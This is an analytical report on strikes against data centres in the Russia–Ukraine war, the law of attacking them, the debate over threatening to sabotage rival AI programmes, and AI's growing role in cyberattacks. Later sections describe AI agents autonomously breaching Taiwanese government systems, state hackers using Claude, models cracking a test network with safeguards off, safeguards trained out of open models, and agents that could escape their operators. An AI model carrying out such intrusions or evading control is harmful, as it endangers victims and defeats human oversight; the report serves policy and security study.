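Ukraine responded overnight on 7–8 October with a drone strike on a Yandex data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. President Zelensky presented it as retaliation, saying, "We always respond in kind." Four more strikes followed in ten days.

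| Date in October 2026 | Place | Owner | AI computing at the site | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Two supercomputers, according to press reports | Fire; complete shutdown |
| 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | None reported | Part of the site disabled |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | One supercomputer, Galushkin | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | AI hub, under construction | Owner gave little detail |
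| 18 | St Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | None reported | Owner gave little detail |

The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. Data centre capacity is usually measured by the electricity a site can draw, and The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the facilities hit in October at roughly 11 per cent of Russia's total. Russians couldn't order taxis, pay through Yandex or use its voice assistant, and some courts postponed hearings because they had lost access to their databases. The disruption also reached other countries where Yandex operates, according to RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*.

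Yandex had restored most services by November, although Kommersant reported that full repairs could take six months. The company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year and changed its terms of service to exclude liability for drone attacks. It also opened new availability zones in undisclosed places and made backups the default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Other Russian companies began looking for servers abroad, despite a policy of keeping data in the country.

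The exchange continued after Ukraine's reply. On 4 December the Russian state news site Vesti reported a strike on a data centre in the Kyiv region, and on 7 December the Russian defence ministry said it had hit an Ukrtelecom data centre in Kharkiv. *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the ministry again gave military use as the reason, saying the centre provided communications to Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine had widened its own campaign from Yandex to a bank and a social network within ten days, but the accounts The Moscow Times and Meduza published in November describe only October strikes. Ukraine may have paused after 18 October or turned to other targets.

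Ukraine's retaliation matched Russia's attack very closely, and Zelensky said publicly what it was for. If visibly proportionate retaliation were enough to stop an exchange, this one should have been among the easier ones to stop. Still, the retaliation may have had some deterrent effect, since Russia might have struck more often without it.

When two sides attack the same kind of target, the side that depends on it more suffers more, as in Manzo's satellite example. Russia began the exchange of attacks on data centres even though its own data was concentrated at home and part of Ukraine's was safe abroad. Russia therefore seems to have had more to lose, though the comparison is rough because outsiders know less about Ukraine's losses than about Yandex's.

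The exchange also took place during a war that was already very violent, which limits what it can show about escalation. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo. On the day Zelensky explained that strike, he also spoke about Russian attacks on Pryluky and Kramatorsk that had killed about 60 people in total. Data centres became a new class of target, which can count as escalation under the definition in *Dangerous Thresholds*, and a Russian minister called the attack on Yandex "unprecedented". But the two governments were already at war, so neither had to decide whether to start one over servers, as a state at peace would if another state struck its data centre.

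### How far AI explains the attacks

Many reports in October described the Ukrainian campaign as a blow against Russian AI, including CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026). A Russian internet activist told the Associated Press that the strikes set the country "far behind in the AI race".

The evidence since then points to a smaller effect. On 26 October Yandex said that the drones had damaged none of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all to new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). Yandex has an interest in reassuring investors, but two weeks later it admitted to losing customers' data. The move must have taken the machines out of use for a while, and replacing other equipment will compete with AI projects for scarce chips and electricity. Both delay Russian AI development, which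 was already well behind. A Kremlin-aligned university had estimated that Russia trailed the United States and China by up to three to five years, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI race.

Ukraine's choice of targets doesn't suggest a campaign against AI either. Sasovo and Vladimir housed supercomputers, but they also ran ordinary cloud services. Kaluga had no reported supercomputer. It was Yandex's largest data centre, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to a statement by the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point reported in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). VKontakte's site served a social network. An AI motive is most plausible at Balakovo, where the data centre was still under construction and had few services to interrupt. But its owner is Russia's largest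 bank, and Ukraine could have attacked the site just to hurt the bank.

Economic pressure fits the whole list better. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places the strikes in a campaign against the infrastructure of Russia's largest businesses. Ukraine had already attacked oil refineries and the warehouses of Wildberries and Ozon, the country's biggest online retailers. A hit on a data centre, like one on a warehouse, can disrupt thousands of firms. Yandex's cloud alone had about 64,000 customers. Zelensky gave retaliation as the reason, which is compatible with an economic motive. Russia's strikes may have prompted Ukraine's, and the prospect of economic damage may have given Ukraine the reason to continue.

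Russia says it struck the sites because they had military uses. This is plausible for some of them, because Ukraine's forces rely heavily on commercial networks, but it has little to do with AI. Russia also hit telecoms equipment, and its announcement about Kharkiv referred to communications services. A wish to wear down civilians would also explain the strikes, and the joke about a digital detox fits that aim better than a purely military one.

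Military AI is a more serious possibility in the Gulf. Amazon is one of four companies that won a Pentagon cloud contract. It is also the main cloud provider for the AI company Anthropic, and Just Security cites reports that American forces were still using Anthropic's Claude Code during the war with Iran. An army that needs answers from an AI system within seconds would also want the servers nearby, because distance adds delay. But the United States normally requires contractors to keep its data on American soil or on its own bases, and no public evidence shows that any military was using the three damaged sites. Iran may have attacked them because of Amazon's work elsewhere.

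Russia and Ukraine would probably have attacked the same buildings even if they had contained no AI, given what else they were bombing. Iran might have done so too, since Amazon is a conspicuous American company and its sites in the Gulf were within easy range. AI seems to matter more to the threats than to the attacks so far. Iran singled out AI facilities in its threat to the Stargate campus and in its October warnings, and the cost and prestige of such facilities make threatening them a useful source of leverage. No known attack has aimed to stop a rival from building advanced AI, a motive that would call for different targets.

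### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict treats every object as either civilian or a military objective, and permits attacks only on military objectives. This distinction is set out in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but Just Security explains that the same rules bind them as customary law.

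A data centre becomes a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its current use or the enemy's intended use. Destroying it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A centre that stores intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI easily meets the first condition, but one that holds only park rangers' personnel files does not.

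An owner's contract with an army is not enough to make a data centre a lawful target, because the test is how that particular building is used. Amazon's work for the Pentagon therefore did not by itself make its Gulf sites lawful targets. Past use is not enough either. If engineers trained a model in a data centre before the war and the army now runs it elsewhere, bombing the centre brings no definite military advantage unless the army still uses it to update the model, or plans to.

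The attacker has to settle these matters before it attacks. On the prevailing view, it must presume that a building is civilian when in doubt, although it does not need complete certainty to attack. Iran's stated reason therefore weakens its legal case, since nobody may bomb a building to find out what it is for. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful attacks on civilian objects if no military was using the Amazon centres or was almost certain to do so.

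If an army rented part of a data centre, the building would be "dual-use", serving both soldiers and civilians, and the whole of it would become a military objective. The rule of proportionality would still forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm were excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker would also have to take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

Governments and lawyers disagree about which civilian damage an attacker must weigh before striking a data centre that also serves the military. The United States and Israel hold that once an indivisible building is a military objective, the attacker need not count damage to its civilian parts, but must still count harm to people inside and to neighbouring houses. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes the other main view, that the attacker must also count damage to servers it can identify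 as purely civilian. Under the first view, the presence of one military customer could remove most of the legal protection of thousands of civilian customers in the same building, who would probably never know about it.

If an army keeps copies of its data in four places, destroying one gains the attacker little, so even moderate civilian harm might be excessive. Destroying a centre with scarce chips that run an army's AI gains the attacker much more, so the law would allow more civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether data is itself an "object". If it isn't, the permanent loss of a hospital's records might not count as damage, although any resulting deaths or injuries would.

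The duty to take precautions can favour a cyberattack over a bomb. In the Red Cross's view, an attacker should hack the enemy army's files to lock it out, rather than burn down the building that holds them, if hacking would bring the same advantage. But the duty covers only feasible precautions, and attackers often lack a suitable way into the network, as earlier examples showed.

Companies can also bring these risks to countries that are not fighting. Israel's military reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the responsible intelligence unit in 2025. An enemy that wanted to destroy those recordings with a missile would have had to bomb Dutch territory, which would have been a bigger problem for it than whether the servers were a military objective.

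For Russia and Ukraine, whether each attack was lawful depends on facts about the site that outsiders mostly lack. If the Kharkiv centre did carry communications for Ukraine's forces, it was probably a military objective, and the dispute would then be about whether the attack was proportionate. Ukraine's stated reason is weaker legally than politically, because Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres therefore can't make Yandex's data centres lawful targets. Kyiv would have to show that the Russian military used them.

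## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme

Since early 2025, strategists have argued over whether a government would attack a rival's data centres to stop it from building more capable AI, and whether the threat of such attacks could help keep the peace.

### The preventive motive

A state has a preventive motive for war when it expects a rival to grow so strong that fighting now looks better than facing that rival later. AI might create this motive if it led to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first country to build it might gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed opponents could not seriously resist.

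A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a government thinks that its rival's AI project, if left alone, has a probability q of putting it at the rival's mercy, at a cost of L. Sabotage would stop the project with probability s, but would start a war with probability w, and the war would cost W. The government expects to do better by attacking than by waiting if

q × s × L > w × W

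With invented values of L = 100, s = 0.5, w = 0.05 and W = 300, the right-hand side is 15. A government that puts q at 0.2 gets 10 on the left-hand side and waits, while one that puts q at 0.4 gets 20 and attacks, even if the rival's project is the same in both cases.

In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that a state might attack because it fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if no such capability is possible. James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks such a capability is probably impossible, because an attacker could not rehearse destroying a whole nuclear arsenal under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep their controls off any network.

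Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three specialists linked to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, are less sure. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they say they know of no AI breakthrough that threatens American military superiority, but that a rival would keep one secret. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, which may be too slow if AI speeds up the search for weaknesses. They think the United States could probably preserve its ability to retaliate by preparing many different weapons, but this would risk an arms race.

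### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing the preventive motive is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

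Their argument begins with two dangers facing the state that is behind. If the leader keeps control of a superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Promises of good behaviour remove neither danger. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months might then become too large for rivals to overcome.

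The argument also requires sabotage to be feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it is, because the data centres used for the most advanced AI are too big and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Reducing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on winning the race.

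Sabotage would escalate in steps, beginning with espionage to find out how far the rival has got. The saboteur might then covertly spoil a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres or their power supplies, and finally to attacks on targets unconnected with AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the destruction of chip supply chains. The plan involves cross-domain escalation, since a state that begins by corrupting files may end by firing missiles. Its advocates hope that the early steps will show how serious the saboteur is and leave the rival time to back down.

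Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it, and they want governments to make those threats less dangerous. For the arrangement to be stable, each side must be able to see and disrupt the other's projects. Governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would also need ways to distinguish such projects from data centres that run consumer services, ideally through inspections. Developers would build in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying their sites in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja present this as a way to get through the years until states can agree on a system they can verify.

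Threats might not be enough to prevent actual sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, although repetition makes cooperation easier in many such games. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that both sides share, such as losing control of AI. These results depend on the values Root assigns to each outcome, and nobody has real data for setting those values.

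### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but the two arrangements work quite differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What each state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disable the rival's AI project |
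| When it would act | After the rival launches a nuclear attack | Before the rival completes its AI |
| Whether it can observe the trigger | Usually, because sensors detect incoming missiles | Often not, because it must infer progress from chips, buildings and stolen secrets |
| Whether its attack would work | Almost certainly | Uncertain, because the victim may repair, rebuild or relocate |
| What the victim could do in return | Little that would save it | Retaliate, with nuclear weapons if it has them |

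Two nuclear powers can own missiles for decades without either having to decide whether the other has gone too far. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a government must keep making that judgement, and if it acts, it attacks a country that has not attacked anyone. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that this inverts Cold War logic, which relied on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

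Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption rather than retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear deterrence. They argue, for example, that sabotage doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, and that it stops a project whether or not the victim knows who was responsible. Even when sabotage works, however, a victim that can't identify the saboteur may still retaliate, possibly against the wrong country. The comparison with Iran is also only partly reassuring, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons with which to respond and Iran had none.

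### Drawing a red line

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI development has no obvious equivalent. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis adds that progress in general skills makes the problem harder. A company that trains a model to write better software probably also makes it better at AI research, even unintentionally. The model may improve further after training, when developers give it new tools, and even they can't reliably predict by how much.

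Hendrycks has suggested drawing the red line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a rival could react. If recursive self-improvement took only days or weeks, the rival might not identify it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

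Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, which will arrive sooner in some fields than in others and take years to turn into weapons or products. If so, there would be no single moment when a rival faced defeat or could justify a war.

Very fast progress would weaken MAIM because sabotage would come too late. Slow progress would weaken it if rivals keep up, because q stays low and they have little reason to attack. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney finds the case for MAIM most plausible between these extremes, when a decisive lead takes months or years to develop. Slow progress is less reassuring if one country falls steadily further behind, because that country may eventually decide it has waited too long.

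Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. But drawing the line there would mean preventing advanced AI rather than policing how countries develop it, and giving up or delaying its benefits.

### Finding a project and stopping it

Even a clear red line would be of little use if rivals could not see when someone crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. A state may also develop AI at many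 sites at once, or in secret.

An essay from the Modern War Institute contrasts this with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused at first to believe the test had happened. A new AI system leaves no fallout, so doubts about it would be much harder to settle.

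Arnold gives the example of an American government that sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a race to superintelligence. Such errors could be common even with good intelligence. If one large project in twenty were a bid for dominance, and analysts detected 90 per cent of these bids but also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless projects, about two-thirds of the projects they flagged would be harmless. A government might still attack for fear of missing a real bid.

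Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but would get them only if the threat already worked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that rivals will spy on each other anyway. This defends MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger, but it doesn't improve the intelligence that states would rely on.

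A state could also steal a rival's AI model instead of sabotaging its programme. A model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, fit in files that a spy can copy. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if China can steal American models, the United States may never gain a decisive lead and China will have no need to attack. A defender of MAIM replied to their essay that theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But a stolen model may not be enough if China has too few chips to make full use of it. Copying also helps the victim of an attack, which can resume work elsewhere if it has stored a copy of its weights safely.

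For similar reasons, Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a programme. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if someone corrupts the model, they can return to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, which attacked a single plant, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

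But delay may be useful because it gives the weaker side time to catch up or negotiate. Delaney also suggests that China could make the United States afraid to trust an American model with military work by inserting a hidden flaw into it, or merely claiming to have done so.

Better cybersecurity could make sabotage more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, rivals will be able to threaten them only with missiles. Delaney therefore lists cybersecurity below the strongest possible level among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour. A country that adopted this policy would make its most valuable models easier for criminals and terrorists to steal, as well as for the rival it hoped to reassure.

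### How a nuclear-armed victim might respond

Wildeford and Delaney consider retaliation the biggest problem with threatening sabotage. In 2018 the United States announced that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be a more serious provocation. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In the calculation above, a credible threat of retaliation raises w × W and can outweigh even a strong preventive motive.

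Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change. Governments now regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous, but once they understand what superintelligence could do, they may see a bid for it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. The saboteur's government might well come to think so, but the victim's government has much less reason to, and its view will determine whether it retaliates. Hendrycks and Khoja also credit a vague American nuclear threat with protecting the power grid, and the same threat would help to protect American data centres from the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

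A threatened state may also see little appeal in giving in. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, objected in 2025 that a state loses essentially as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. This is more convincing for a spoiled training run than for a bombed data centre, which the owner could have used for other paid work if it had stopped the project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats are useful even against a determined rival, because they force it to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions.

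Delaney's review estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would work as predicted in a case where the United States is ahead. This figure is the product of three probabilities. The first is a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If that happens, Delaney puts the chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent. If they do, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

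The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would not involve war, because the United States might move its work to better-protected sites instead. On these figures, which are one analyst's guesses, there would be two failures of this kind for every three successes.

Weaker countries may be more willing to take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, with little hope of winning an AI race, might prefer preventive war if it could not disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their models.

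### Resilience as an alternative

The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, has urged policymakers to put *Superintelligence Strategy* into practice. In early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that American or Chinese officials thought in the paper's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports on official Chinese views described a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

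Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also hide, disperse and defend its data centres and prepare society to cope with AI-enabled attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition to advanced AI, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down.

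These proposals conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race between fortified projects would cause panic. Mazarr thinks that a state confident of surviving an attack has less reason to launch one. This argument is stronger if progress is gradual, because neither side then has to fear that a fortified project will suddenly give its rival a decisive advantage.

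The wartime strikes of 2026 have given companies an ordinary reason to disperse and hide their data centres, as Yandex has begun to do. If an American or Chinese company did the same, the rival government would have to decide whether the company was protecting its customers' data or hiding a bid for superintelligence.

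## AI in cyberattacks, and whether cyberattacks escalate

Sabotaging a rival's AI project with malware takes the same skills as any other cyberattack. The attacker finds a flaw in the target's software, writes code to exploit it, moves from the first computer to the ones they are targeting, and then copies, alters or destroys what is there. Until recently every step needed skilled people, who were scarce and slow. AI systems can now do much of the work. States have rarely answered cyberattacks with force, but they developed that pattern when serious attacks were difficult and fairly uncommon.

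### How well AI can hack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weakness planted for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost. It was only in April that AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

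| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. In about eleven weeks, the median time fell by nearly two-thirds and the median cost by about three-fifths. Cost limits how many operations an attacker can run at once. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on networks like this one, although a real operation would have other expenses.

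The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off the safeguards that restrict public users. An attack that takes 15 hours also gives an alert defender that long to notice it. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, told organisations to reassess their resilience in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

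Safeguards on the best models may not limit access to these abilities for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train away its safeguards. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could appear between January and April 2027.

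Attackers have also begun to use AI to find flaws outside the laboratory. In May, Google announced the first known case of hackers using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw nobody else knew about (Rowe, *Google Reports a First*, 2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws, and which kinds they discover. Small groups may benefit most. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes both criminals and states using AI to automate their attacks and run more of them.

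### How states have used AI

Nearly all documented state operations that used AI were for spying. Several appear in *The End of the Gray Zone?* by Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), whose lead authors work at the technology companies Dreadnode and Cisco. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude throughout an operation, from studying targets to copying their data. Another Chinese group used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecoms companies and government databases. Ukrainian investigators found malware linked to Russian military intelligence that queried an AI model while running and selected documents to steal.

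In these cases AI mostly assisted people, but it did more than that in an attack on Taiwan in early July 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that, over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The Israeli security firm Dream called it the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had carried out an intrusion, but it reported no disruption and did not name a culprit.

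AI is also increasing the number of attacks. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attack volume after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development, according to Lee. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes one campaign, discovered in June, that used Claude and DeepSeek against government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan and against financial firms on three continents. In December, American officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to break into several agencies' systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. Beijing denies such accusations, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

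Mass hacking predates AI agents, however. In August the US Justice Department seized web domains belonging to a Chinese contractor group that had scanned foreign networks since 2018, using a system people had built years before AI agents were available. The group's clients included China's security ministry and its army. The seizure, made under a court order, was a typical government response, even though the group had targeted NASA and the US Senate and got into Energy Department laboratories.

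### How AI helps defenders

Software owners can find and repair flaws with the same tools that attackers use to find them. At the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had hidden flaws. They found 86 per cent of the flaws, up from 37 per cent a year earlier, and correctly repaired 68 per cent. Bahrami and colleagues also report that Google's Big Sleep agent identified a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers knew about and were about to exploit. The flaw was repaired 48 hours after detection. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

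In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examined how AI might change nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict. Lohn found no single answer to how AI would change the balance. Defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, while attackers choose whom to strike and when, and often need only one success.

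Bahrami and colleagues think attackers are ahead for now, because attackers can run AI without restrictions while defenders must satisfy procurement and compliance rules. They work at Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents, so they have some interest in saying this, but their point about rules is sound. A repair protects only those who install it. A large cloud company can do that within hours, but a small organisation, as Lohn observes, can't afford a big security team. If AI gives attackers and defenders the same list of flaws, it will help organisations that fix them quickly and hurt those that don't. Many of the slower organisations run water, power and health services, where an attack is most likely to harm civilians and create pressure for a forceful response.

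### More intrusions, less control and unclear motives

Even if states almost always respond to intrusions with restraint, more intrusions give them more chances to misjudge one. Suppose each intrusion independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off an international crisis. The chance of at least one crisis in a year would then be about 1 per cent with 1,000 intrusions and about 63 per cent with 100,000.

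Taiwan's experience suggests that the risk does not grow in proportion to the number of attacks. Its government networks faced 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. If each attempt carried the risk in the example, Taiwan would have had about 24 crises a day in 2024. Most attempts fail, and a failed attempt carries far less risk than a successful break-in. But officials and executives in Taiwan mentioned the figure to Lee without alarm, which suggests that people also get used to being hacked. They may then miss a serious intrusion, and the attacker may wrongly conclude that they will tolerate anything.

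Governments also have less control over who uses a capable AI tool. The developer of Artex withdrew it on 8 October 2026, but copies and a paid edition stayed in use, according to an FBI alert described in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor for a third party. A state may try and fail to stop attacks from its territory, and its rival may not believe that it tried.

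A cyberattack can also spread beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine, which spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) fear that autonomous agents could do worse, because software that escapes its operators' control can copy itself and keep running, while a robot soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. They also think states would design such agents to attack infrastructure, because threats to power and water are useful for coercion. They knew of no fully autonomous military agent in use, and judged that AI was least reliable at choosing and carrying out the final action. The attack on Taiwan a year later was closer to their description, though its agents stole data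 and destroyed nothing.

An intruder's motives are hard to judge because spying and sabotage begin the same way. An intruder who can copy files can usually delete them too. The confusion that Acton fears over nuclear forces could also arise over power stations. In 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had entered power, water and communications networks to be able to disrupt them in a future crisis. Specialists call this pre-positioning. The agents that turned towards Taiwan's energy companies may have been looking for documents or for a way to cause blackouts, and whoever sent them may not have decided which.

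AI could either worsen or reduce this ambiguity. Bahrami and colleagues imagine a system that maintains several routes into a target at all times and replaces any that the defender closes. A government that discovered such a system would have good reason to see it as preparation for war. But an army confident that its agents could break into a network within a day would have less need to install anything years beforehand, and could stay out of its rival's power grid in peacetime. No public evidence suggests that any state has chosen to do this.

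American policy also accepts frequent contact with adversaries. Since 2018 US Cyber Command has practised "persistent engagement", which means disrupting adversaries' hacking continuously rather than waiting to retaliate. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) quotes a senior US cyber strategist as wanting to "constrain their options before they act". Automation would let both sides carry out more of these operations, and each would find the other's agents in its networks more often.

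### The record of restraint

The best evidence on how states respond comes from datasets of known incidents. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber incidents in only 20 of 126 active rivalries between states from 2001 to 2011, and most were minor. They extended the data with Benjamin Jensen in *Cyber Strategy* (2018), which counted 192 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2014. Only about one in twenty changed the target's behaviour in the way the attacker wanted. The evidence of mild replies that Borghard and Lonergan cite comes from the same years.

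These counts leave out secret operations, including secret retaliation. A government that secretly hacked its attacker back would appear in them to have done nothing. The data are more reliable on retaliation with bombs, which is hard to hide. But the data can't show how states would react to a cyberattack much worse than any so far, and they end years before AI agents could hack.

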